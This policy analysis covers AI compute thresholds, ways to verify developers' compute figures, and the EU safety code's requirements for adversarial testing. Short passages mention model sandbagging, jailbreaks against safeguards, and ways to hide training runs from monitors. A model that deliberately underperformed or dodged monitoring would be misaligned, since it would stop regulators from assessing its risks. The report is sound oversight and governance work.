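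Heim and Koessler's recommendation that regulators count only pre-training compute is now outdated. They made it because fine-tuning usually added about one per cent to the total, and never more than about 14 per cent in the large models they knew of. Reinforcement learning has since taken a larger share, as the estimate of about 20 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 suggests. A developer could now shift much of its effort into the stage they would leave out, so the European and state rules are right to include it.

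### Small models and efficiency gains

Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, thinks the link between compute and risk changes too quickly for any fixed compute threshold to work. Her main evidence is the progress of small models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, the best daily scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.59 per cent to 77.15 per cent in two years. She also points out that Llama 3 8B, with eight billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

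These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem, because they are based on parameters, while the legal thresholds are set in operations. Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. The usual formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, so the better model had less than a twentieth of the parameters but used about a fifth of the compute. Both models are below the European and American thresholds. The comparisons show that developers can get more from the same compute, but not that a model below 10^25 can match one above 10^26 released at the same time.

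The trend in efficiency is a more serious problem. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly 3x a year. Their 95 per cent interval ran from five to 14 months. The effect on a model that needs 10^26 operations today would be:

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute for the same performance two years later | Time until it needs less than 10^25 |
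|---|---|---|
| 1.8x (halving every 14 months) | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 3x | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 5.3x (halving every 5 months) | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.4 years |

At 3x a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of nine in two years. A model as capable as the first ones above the American line would then barely exceed the European one, and at the fastest rate it would fall well below both. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, using data that end in 2023. The compute needed for a particular dangerous ability could fall at a different rate, so the table is only a rough guide to how long a threshold lasts.

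Chips are also getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computing power per dollar of machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. Together with a 3x efficiency gain, this would cut the cost of the $126 million model to about $7 million in two years, an amount that a company with almost no revenue could raise.

### Compute spent after training

A developer can also improve a model's answers by using more compute when the model runs, either by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and keeping the best. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has an 87 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 200 independent attempts. Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise the right answer, which is easy for working code and much harder for an untested laboratory procedure.

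Inference, the running of a trained model, does not count as training compute, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither the AI Act's threshold nor the revoked American order addresses it. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 in a model that reasons longer or makes more attempts, though this hundredfold figure is an illustration rather than an experimental result. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) makes the same general argument but adds that the gains level off. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual inference compute might not be able to use most of it.

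Counting inference compute toward the threshold would not be straightforward. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so a very long answer of ten million tokens takes 2 × 10^18 operations. That is negligible beside 10^25, even though the answer might be dangerous. The total across all users would reach 10^25 after five million such answers, but it would mostly measure the model's popularity. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* similarly concludes that a threshold combining training and inference would depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself.

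Heim and Koessler accept that improvements after pre-training, including better prompting, can raise a model's performance as much as using five to 20 times the training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations could match an unimproved one trained with 10^26. They argue that smaller models are still unlikely to overtake models trained with far more compute, because developers can improve large models too, sometimes by more. This argument holds if the law aims to find the best models of the day, but it doesn't address concerns about a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen. A small model that acquires that ability is dangerous however good the larger ones are.

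### Distilled and specialised models

Some developers reach high performance with little counted compute by building on work others have already done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and the reuse of existing models as ways to stay below a threshold. To address distillation, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. A regulator would still have to establish which model the developer had distilled.

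Specialised biological models are harder to pick out by compute. According to Heim and Koessler, they generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and data quality matters much more. The 2023 order gave them a lower line, but Hooker reports that one model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it by a factor of six and did not appear to present much more risk than earlier models. A developer could also have avoided the lower line by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense in biology. SB 53 has no separate biological line and covers only foundation models with broad uses, so it excludes a dangerous but narrow biological tool however much compute was used to train it.

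### How many models each line catches

The number of models above a fixed line grows quickly as developers spend more. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported using more than 10^25 FLOP. They knew of a few others, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, that outsiders estimated to be over that line. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25. Its estimates also put a few models, including xAI's Grok 3, above 10^26.

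*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with the number added rising each year. If these forecasts are right, the American 10^26 threshold will cover more models in 2028 than the European 10^25 threshold did when the AI Act's duties began in 2025, and it would no longer single out a few unusually advanced systems.

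A compute threshold can also miss important models, because a company's best model is not always the one that used the most training compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. OpenAI had concentrated on reinforcement learning for a smaller model instead of another very large pre-training run. Epoch expected total compute to rise again once OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning, so this was probably a pause in the trend. If a model like this stayed below 10^26, SB 53 would not treat it as a frontier model, although its developer would still be covered because of its larger models.

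### Other ways to choose

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which a working group prepared for Governor Newsom in June 2025, found compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on development cost, but recommended that regulators usually combine it with other measures. It was sceptical of general thresholds based on developer size. SB 53 followed the advice to combine measures, but the measure it added was revenue, which reflects developer size.

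| Trigger | What it misses | Cost of applying it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Well-funded laboratories with few sales | Very low, because companies already keep accounts |
| Research spending | Cheap models built on other companies' work | Moderate, because someone must decide what counts as AI research |
| Capability tests | Abilities that testers fail to draw out, and all risks before training | High, because every candidate needs expert testing |
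| Distance from the frontier | Older models whose abilities are still dangerous | Moderate to high, because the regulator needs data on every leading model |
| Designation by a regulator | Models the regulator hasn't heard of | High for each case, including a hearing and possible litigation |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about. But testers can show that a model has an ability more easily than they can prove it lacks one, and small changes in a prompt can produce very different results. A developer can also choose favourable tests, or a model can deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Executive Order 14409 nevertheless relies on its classified hacking test. Relying on such a test is easier to manage in a voluntary scheme for one type of risk than in a law under which every company must know in advance whether it is covered.

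Heim and Koessler also consider "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for efficiency gains. A model trained with 10^25 operations would count as 9 × 10^25 if its methods were nine times as efficient as a reference model's. This would correct the drift in the table above, but researchers don't agree on which measure of performance to use, and the figure could reveal a company's technical advances to its rivals. Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for now.

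Hooker would replace the fixed line with a moving one that selects the top five to ten per cent of each year's models, ranked by an index of several risk measures. Regulators would always have models to examine, but the share selected would be the same whether none of that year's models were dangerous or half of them were. Someone would also have to score every model to find the top ones, including the thousands of modified models that hobbyists publish each year.

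Other proposals set the line by distance from the leaders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projected that this kind of threshold would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which a regulator could plausibly handle. But a developer would need to know its rivals' compute to tell whether it was covered, and most of them no longer publish it. A model can also drop out of the category without becoming any safer. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 can still do so in 2028, when it may be two years behind the best.

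### What a filter needs to get right

The defenders' main reply is that a compute threshold is only needed to select which models to examine. Heim and Koessler compare it to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks. The user count is used to select platforms for scrutiny, not to show that they are harmful, and what happens next depends on the assessment. On this view, compute should likewise trigger notification and testing, and the test results should determine which safeguards a model needs.

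This is a good answer to the complaint that the line catches harmless models. The developer of such a model has to do some reporting and testing, and in Europe can contest the presumption. It is a much weaker answer to the complaint that the line misses dangerous models, because nobody may run the later test that would correct the mistake. Efficiency gains, distillation, long reasoning and narrow biological models all cause such misses.

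Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was among the current models, partly answers this objection by arguing that new dangers will probably appear first in the models with the most compute. If so, a threshold gives regulators a warning, even though models trained with less compute will later reach the same abilities without crossing it. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, regulators would have about two years between the first model to reach it with 10^26 operations and the first to reach it with 10^25. That is enough time to learn what the ability involves and prepare for its spread, provided that someone tests the first model properly.

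A compute line therefore works better as an early warning than as a boundary around dangerous models, and it needs some way of adding the models it misses. The AI Act lets the Commission designate them. SB 53 instead requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions. Lowering the compute threshold would keep up with efficiency gains but bring in more small developers, while raising it would keep the list short but let more capable models go unexamined.

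## Checking a developer's compute figure from outside

Every compute threshold in force depends on a figure the developer calculates itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* examined the European, American and British arrangements in April 2026 and found that none included an independent technical way to check whether a reported figure was right, or whether a developer had reported all its large training runs. The reporting rule the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would also have relied on companies' own answers.

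An outside check either confirms the compute figure for a run the developer has declared or finds a run that nobody declared. Confirming a declared figure is easier because the regulator knows which company, model and machines to ask about. Finding an undeclared run requires knowing where the AI chips are and having some idea of how they're being used.

### What a bill can confirm

Cloud providers already record chip use for billing, and these records are the easiest evidence to obtain about a declared run. Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the European line, and its provider billed it for 12 million H100-hours. At their 16-bit peak speed, those chips would have performed 4.3 × 10^25 operations, so the declared figure implies a utilisation of 21 per cent, at the bottom of the usual range. At 40 per cent, the total would be 1.7 × 10^25, which is above the line.

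The regulator would then have a good reason to ask for the utilisation logs, but the bill alone wouldn't prove the developer's figure wrong. The chips may have run inefficiently, or spent some of the time on evaluations and failed experiments, which don't count towards the threshold. A small bill is more conclusive, because one million H100-hours can't produce 10^25 operations even at the chip's faster 8-bit peak. A developer with that bill and no other chips must be below the threshold.

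### Re-running parts of the training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes checking the training itself. The scheme is meant to let governments enforce rules on large training runs, or check each other's compliance with a treaty, and it works roughly like this:

1. Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, occasionally takes a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory. It computes a hash of the snapshot, which is a short digital fingerprint, and stores the hash where an inspector can retrieve it later.
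2. The developer keeps a training transcript. This contains the training data, code and settings, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.
3. An inspector collects the hashes from a sample of chips. The developer must match each one to a point in a transcript.
4. The verifier chooses some segments of the transcript, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
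5. If the results match, the verifier can work out the run's compute from the transcript.

Changing a single weight changes the hash completely, so a developer can't easily write a false transcript afterwards that matches the stored hashes. Without the hashes, the developer could submit a genuine transcript of a smaller run.

Re-running a sample of a training run's segments costs much less than repeating the whole run. For a 10^25 FLOP run divided into 1,000 segments of equal length, repeating 30 of them uses 3 per cent of the original compute, or about 210,000 H100-hours, which would cost around $380,000 at $1.80 an hour. If a tenth of the segments were false, 30 random checks would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

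If only one segment were false, the same checks would find it 3 per cent of the time. The verifier should therefore also compare neighbouring checkpoints, which requires no training, and re-run any segment with unusually large weight changes. The developer has to store all those checkpoints in the meantime. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the weights alone take about 810 gigabytes per checkpoint at two bytes per weight, so 1,000 checkpoints take about 810 terabytes. Restarting training exactly also requires storing the running averages that the training software keeps for each weight.

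When a verifier re-runs a segment of training from a checkpoint, the result doesn't exactly match the original, even if the developer's record is honest. Chips round the result of each operation, and a large cluster may add the same numbers in a different order each time, so tiny differences arise and grow as training continues. The verifier therefore needs a tolerance loose enough for honest developers to pass but tight enough to catch false records. Shorter segments leave less time for the differences to grow but require more checkpoints.

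The tolerance also limits what a re-run can prove about the training data. A completely different data set would produce noticeably different weights, but adding a few documents to trillions of tokens might change the weights less than rounding does. Re-running therefore seems better for confirming how much training took place than for confirming every document the developer used.

No one has built this for a frontier model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* traces the idea to "proof of learning", a 2021 method by Jia and colleagues that also relies on saved weights and replayed segments. It notes that existing schemes of this kind lack a proof of security and that none can handle frontier-scale training without prohibitive overhead. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype of a related but more limited system. An engineer submits a training job to a platform, which runs it and issues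 a signed record with hashes of the materials. Anyone can then check whether someone has altered the files. The prototype handles only classification and regression on tables and images, which are far smaller tasks than training a language model on thousands of chips.

### How many chips to inspect

The hashes can also reveal a training run that the developer did not report. If an inspector finds a hash that matches no declared transcript, the chip's owner has to explain what the chip was training.

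Suppose 1 per cent of a country's AI chips hold evidence of an undeclared run. An inspector who checks one chip at random has a 99 per cent chance of finding no evidence. If the inspector checks 300 chips, that chance falls to 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, which leaves about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip that holds evidence.

The number of chips an inspector must sample depends on the share of chips involved and hardly at all on the country's total. In a country with a million H100s, 1 per cent is 10,000 chips, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The same 10,000 chips are only 0.05 per cent of that total, so an inspector sampling worldwide would need to pick about 6,000 chips for the same confidence.

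This arithmetic assumes that the list of chips is complete. If the run used only unlisted chips, inspecting the listed ones cannot find it. The arithmetic also assumes that no one has tampered with the logs. If someone had erased the evidence from half the chips involved, the 300 inspections would have a 78 per cent chance of finding the run instead of 95 per cent. The firmware must also have taken at least one snapshot while the run was on the chip, and the owner must not be able to predict which chips the inspector will choose.

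### Signals from an undeclared run

Since no chip keeps such logs today, a regulator looking for an undeclared run has to use other signals.

| Method | Signal | What it can't tell apart | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | Chip-hours, chip types and network set-up | Training and other heavy use | Deployed for billing |
| Workload classifiers | Power, bandwidth and processor activity | Disguised training and permitted work | Deployable with cooperative users |
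| Current probe on a chip | Electrical current over time | Training and other undeclared work | Prototype |
| Network taps | Traffic entering and leaving a cluster | Permitted and prohibited work, without further checks | Proposed |
| Site electricity meters | Total power use | AI and other steady loads | Deployed for billing |
| Satellite images | Buildings and cooling equipment | Small data centres and ordinary buildings | Works above about 10 megawatts |
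| Chip registry | Each chip's identity, owner and location | Lawful and unlawful use of a chip | Proposed, feasible soon |
| On-chip counters | Operations performed | One model's training and another's, without workload records | Basic counters deployed; tamper-resistant ones proposed |

Cloud records are the obvious place to start, because a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about seven million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, which is hard to overlook on a bill. But each provider has only its own records, and none of them cover training on chips a company owns. A run split between providers may look unremarkable to each of them unless they share information.

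Classifiers are meant to identify training from the pattern of activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures on data from an MIT computing centre. Even at that accuracy, most flags could be wrong if large training runs are rare. If 100 out of 10,000 jobs are large runs, and the classifier mislabels 5 per cent of large runs and 5 per cent of other jobs, it will flag 95 large runs and 495 other jobs, so only about one flag in six would be correct.

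According to the same study, nobody had systematically tested classifiers against people trying to hide training as of April. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes two tests from this year that have now done so. Gargiulo and Kulp identified training with 97 per cent accuracy from the current a chip drew, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 per cent using activity data from nine types of chip. Both classifiers also caught most disguised training, but against some disguises they hadn't learned from, detection fell to 43 per cent in Rahman and Tajdari's test and to between 48 and 88 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's. A second test by Gargiulo and Kulp raised their detection rate to at least 98 per cent.

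### An experiment with one chip

Kimpson, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, took a different approach in November. His software learns what permitted work looks like, rather than what training looks like. It flags anything that doesn't look like permitted work, so the verifier doesn't need to anticipate every way a developer might disguise training.

He clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The permitted activity was idle time and answering users' requests with a small language model. The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows containing prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

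Less than half an hour of that activity was model use, and the rest was idle time. The data are consistent with as many as 6.3 false alarms an hour during use. Even at the observed rate, 10,000 chips would produce over 1,100 false alarms an hour. A verifier could reduce this number by acting only when many chips raise an alarm together, as they would if a large run started on all of them, but nobody has tested that. The model had only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson didn't try disguises adapted to his detector.

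The most useful result may be that the method can fail without a verifier noticing. In one test, the recordings used to set the alarm level included idle time, but those used to teach the software what was permitted did not. This set the alarm level so high that the software missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on permitted work, so a verifier would have thought it was working. Training hidden in the original recordings had a similar effect. Inspectors would therefore have to be present when the recordings are made, repeat them over several days, and regularly test the monitor with training they start themselves.

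Even a correct alarm shows only that the chip ran something undeclared. The software responds to a scientific calculation much as it does to training, so someone still has to investigate.

A verifier can also use power measurements to estimate how much computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives an upper limit on the hidden computing that a given power record allows. The limit becomes much tighter if the verifier can re-run the declared work, presumably because the re-run shows how much power that work should have used. Records of the cluster's traffic could help with the re-run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway device that would record everything entering and leaving a cluster for a verifier to check later. Deciding whether the recorded work was allowed would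 be a separate step.

### Finding the chips

None of these instruments can be installed at a site the regulator doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, argue that finding hidden sites will be the first part of enforcement to fail as the amount of compute worth hiding gets smaller.

By one estimate, the smallest data centre that can be identified in satellite images has about 10,000 H100s, which draw roughly 10 megawatts. A site of that size needs large cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below. That is a single study with very few small sites, so the real limit could well be lower, especially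 for intelligence agencies. Deliberate concealment would raise the limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. A utility can easily find a 10-megawatt load, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also run day and night. A site with 100 H100s draws about as much power as a mid-size commercial customer, of which there are millions.

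At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take almost ten months to reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A developer that wanted to reach it sooner would need more chips, and satellites could probably find a site that large. Only 1,000 H100s would reach the European threshold in the same time. Developers can also spread training over several sites. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, start-ups have trained models of up to ten billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier.

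To build a registry, inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to its data centre, since very few companies can make advanced AI chips or their memory. Older chips are harder to trace. Of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's estimate, 15.7 million have a known owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million might remain unaccounted for after further work. A million H100s in one place could reach 10^25 FLOP in seven hours. The unaccounted-for chips are surely not all in one place, but their combined computing power is large compared with the thresholds.

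A registry also needs to confirm that a chip is still where its owner says it is. Trusted servers can send the chip a cryptographic challenge and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

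### Counting inside the chip

An on-chip counter would come closest to measuring what the law regulates. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and network traffic, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and whoever controls the chip's firmware can tamper with them. They may be good enough for checking a cooperative company's figure, but not for catching a company determined to lie.

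Researchers have proposed two sturdier designs. One scatters about 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each of which must receive regular authorisation to keep working. At 40,000 transistors each, they would take up about half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The other puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything the AI chip sends and receives and erases its secrets if someone breaks in. This might slow the chip down, but nobody has published an estimate of how much. Neither design has been manufactured. Even a perfect counter would only give a total for each chip, and someone would still have to work out which operations belonged to which model.

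Existing chips can also run work in a protected area that the machine's owner can't inspect or alter, and then issue a signed statement about what ran there. This could let a developer prove a fact about its training without revealing the code. The versions reviewed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* worked on single chips rather than whole clusters, so they suited a short evaluation better than a frontier training run.

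### Thresholds in treaty proposals

Some advocates of an international treaty want limits that would make detection much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set limits on training compute: those of Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre, all from 2025. The last column of the table below shows how long a site at the edge of satellite detection would take to reach the banned level of compute at 40 per cent utilisation.

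| Proposal | Ban above | Licensing or monitoring above | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP, or 16 H100s | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not specified | 29 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 8 years |

A ban at 10^27 mostly concerns very large sites, which are hard to hide. Under a ban at 10^24, a site with 100 H100s could break the treaty in ten months, and satellites would be practically useless for detecting it, so enforcement would depend on the registry and on informants. Looser limits would also become harder to enforce over time. If efficiency tripled every year, a ban at 10^27 would have to drop to 10^25 in about four years to keep blocking the same abilities.

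### How ready the methods are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative. Cloud records, coarse power monitoring and physical inspections are deployable now, as are classifiers where users cooperate. Chip registries and software-based location checks are near-term, while proof of training and tamper-resistant counters still require research. The study cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began now, they would be widespread some time between 2032 and 2034. Such designs can be imposed on the whole industry because chipmaking is concentrated, but according to the study, that concentration will probably weaken between about 2032 and 2036.

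These ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work. Ansari, who wrote the study, added a partial check in September to a companion taxonomy of 20 mechanisms for monitoring models in use. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. Fifteen of the 20 build on technology already in commercial production, but Ansari considers none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

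Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about known sites. They think it is technically possible to control these sites even with imperfect instruments, because inspectors can switch off any chips they can't verify. That may be right for a treaty that gives inspectors this power. But neither the AI Act nor the American state laws put inspectors in data centres, so regulators enforcing those laws depend much more on the instruments.

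### Trade secrets, privacy and tampering

Developers have strong reason to resist a re-run, since the transcript contains their weights, data and training methods. In theory, a zero-knowledge proof would solve this by showing that a calculation is correct without revealing its contents, but Shavit considers such proofs too inefficient for training at this scale. He suggests doing the re-run on a neutral cluster that both the developer and the verifier trust. This would keep secrets from the inspectors, but the cluster would hold some of the most valuable files in the industry and would need protection at least as good as the developer's own.

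Cloud monitoring raises a privacy problem because providers would be reporting on customers who have mostly done nothing wrong. To reduce the problem, providers could add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a threshold, without looking at code or data. This is a fairly small intrusion, since providers already have the numbers. Classifiers that examine activity more closely are harder to justify for ordinary customers, particularly if five out of six flags are wrong.

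The objection to on-chip mechanisms is that the chip's owner is the one with a motive to tamper with it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that it is enough if tampering costs more than complying or leaves traces an inspector can find. A state laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing so on thousands would be impractical. A backdoor inserted during design or manufacture is more worrying, because it would affect every chip in the production run. Such attacks matter most for treaties between rival states. A company reporting under the AI Act or SB 53 is more likely to alter software than to open up chips. Signed firmware, which the H100 already checks at startup, makes altering software considerably harder.

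## What the European safety code asks of an adversarial test

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models classed as posing systemic risk to evaluate those models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", to find and reduce systemic risks. Recital 114 adds that the tests should take place before the model's first release and may be internal or external.

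The detailed requirements are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a 40-page text that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted after taking comments from more than a thousand companies, researchers and campaigners. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it, according to Kodama and Chen. A company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, can try to show the Commission that it complies with the law by comparing its own measures with the code's one by one.

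### Choosing what to test

A signatory must always examine four risks:

- The model could help someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, or cause an accident of that kind.
- People could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model.
- The model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- Someone could use the model to manipulate large populations or important decision-makers.

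It must also look for other systemic risks, such as harm to public mental health. When the code came out, no developer's safety framework comprehensively covered all four compulsory risks, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Meta's left out loss of control, and Anthropic's did not address manipulation.

For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the model could lead to harm. The code calls this risk modelling, though most people in the field call it threat modelling. In a biological scenario, the developer might identify the steps where a small group without expert help usually fails, then test whether the model gets people past them. A high score on a general biology exam would be much weaker evidence of danger.

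The developer must also estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be a probability distribution or even a single word such as "moderate".

The code lists red-teaming as one of several ways to test a model, along with methods such as question sets, simulated tasks and studies that compare how well people do with and without the model's help. Developers can't skip red-teaming, because Article 55 makes adversarial testing compulsory and the code separately requires attacks on the safeguards. They must also do some open-ended testing to find behaviour that nobody thought to look for.

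The developer must complete a full assessment before releasing a model. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it has chosen, such as a certain amount of training compute.

The evaluations in a full assessment must meet three standards of rigour: internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test itself. A developer can show this with large samples, repeated runs under different conditions and checks that the test questions did not leak into the training data. External validity means the result is a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means other people can get the same result with the same data and code. Samwald and colleagues offer these checks as examples, so a developer may choose others.

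### How the number of attempts changes the result

Elicitation has to be good enough to match both the attackers in the developer's scenarios and the model's expected users. If customers will run the model as a coding agent with a terminal and a browser, a test in a plain chat window is inadequate. If the weights will be public and the likely attackers know how to fine-tune a model, the testers should fine-tune it too.

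The number of attempts also affects the result. A model that solves a task in 10 per cent of single attempts has about an 88 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts, because the chance of failing all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 5 | In 20 | In 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
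| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

The number of attempts a model gets at each task can change whether its risk is judged acceptable. The code requires developers to define measurable risk tiers, mostly by what a model can do. Suppose a developer's highest acceptable tier ends where a model solves half of a set of 50 hacking tasks, and its new model has a 10 per cent chance of solving any task on each attempt. With one attempt per task, the model would solve about five and stay within the tier. With 20 attempts per task, it would solve about 44, and the developer would have to add safeguards or hold the model back.

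The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent and that the tasks are equally hard for the model. A different model might solve the same five tasks every time and never solve the other 45. Its average would also be 10 per cent, but it would still solve only five tasks after 20 attempts at each. Testers can tell the two models apart only by repeating each task.

Developers report results from repeated attempts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) checked eight companies' disclosures about leading models against the code's requirements. The disclosures included cyber tests with flexible token limits and "pass@5" results in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Under pass@5, a task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model with a 10 per cent success rate per attempt would score 41 per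 cent, so a reader can't compare that figure with another company's single-attempt score.

The code does not specify how many attempts testers must make, or the skills or budget of the attacker they must match. It is much more precise about theft of model weights, where developers must guard against outside attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A similar definition for misuse would make test results easier to compare, although a budget suited to hacking might make little sense for biology or manipulation.

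Testers also have to minimise the risk of sandbagging. Extra attempts don't help much, because the model can do badly on purpose every time. Fine-tuning it on similar tasks may bring out the hidden ability.

### Attacking the safeguards

A developer must also test whether its safeguards withstand jailbreaks and attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. The more it relies on the safeguards, the more effort it should put into testing them. Refusals matter little if a model can't help with a cyberattack even after thorough elicitation. But if the model can help, and the developer releases it because a classifier blocks such requests, the safety case depends mostly on the classifier.

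The European safety code, by Samwald and colleagues, asks developers to consider whether their safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has already got past them and how likely they are to become less effective. The last point matters because a test covers only the attacks known at the time, and people keep inventing new ones. The code does not set a minimum number of attacks or a maximum success rate.

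### Testers and their access

The people who run the evaluations need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. A PhD, three years of relevant work or a widely used evaluation method of their own would all be suitable evidence. The code also says what testers should receive:

| Resource | What the code asks for | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Time | At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods | Whether a particular test needs more or less |
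| Model access | Versions with the fewest safeguards, and internal data where appropriate | Which internal data the test requires |
| Information | Specifications, system prompt, relevant training data and earlier results, as appropriate | How much is relevant |
| Compute | Enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats | The amount |
| Staff and engineering | Enough to run the tests and fix faults that lower the scores | The amount |

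The version with the fewest safeguards is often a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to answer requests without refusing. Internal data can include the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its answer), its activations (the numbers the network calculates on the way to an answer) and its logits (the raw scores for each possible next token). These may let a tester see that a model had nearly reached a dangerous answer or was reasoning about being in a test.

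Broad access also creates more opportunities to steal or leak the model, so developers may take security into account. The concern is reasonable, but developers could easily use it to justify giving outsiders little more than a chat interface.

The code requires an independent external evaluation in addition to the developer's own. This goes further than recital 114, which accepts internal tests. External evaluators should get the same kinds of access, time and resources as internal teams, and the developer may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission.

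To count as independent, evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must be free to reach their own conclusions. The code does not define when a fee becomes financial dependence. A university laboratory paid for one test would probably qualify, but a small company that gets most of its income from one developer is harder to classify.

### When a developer can skip the outside test

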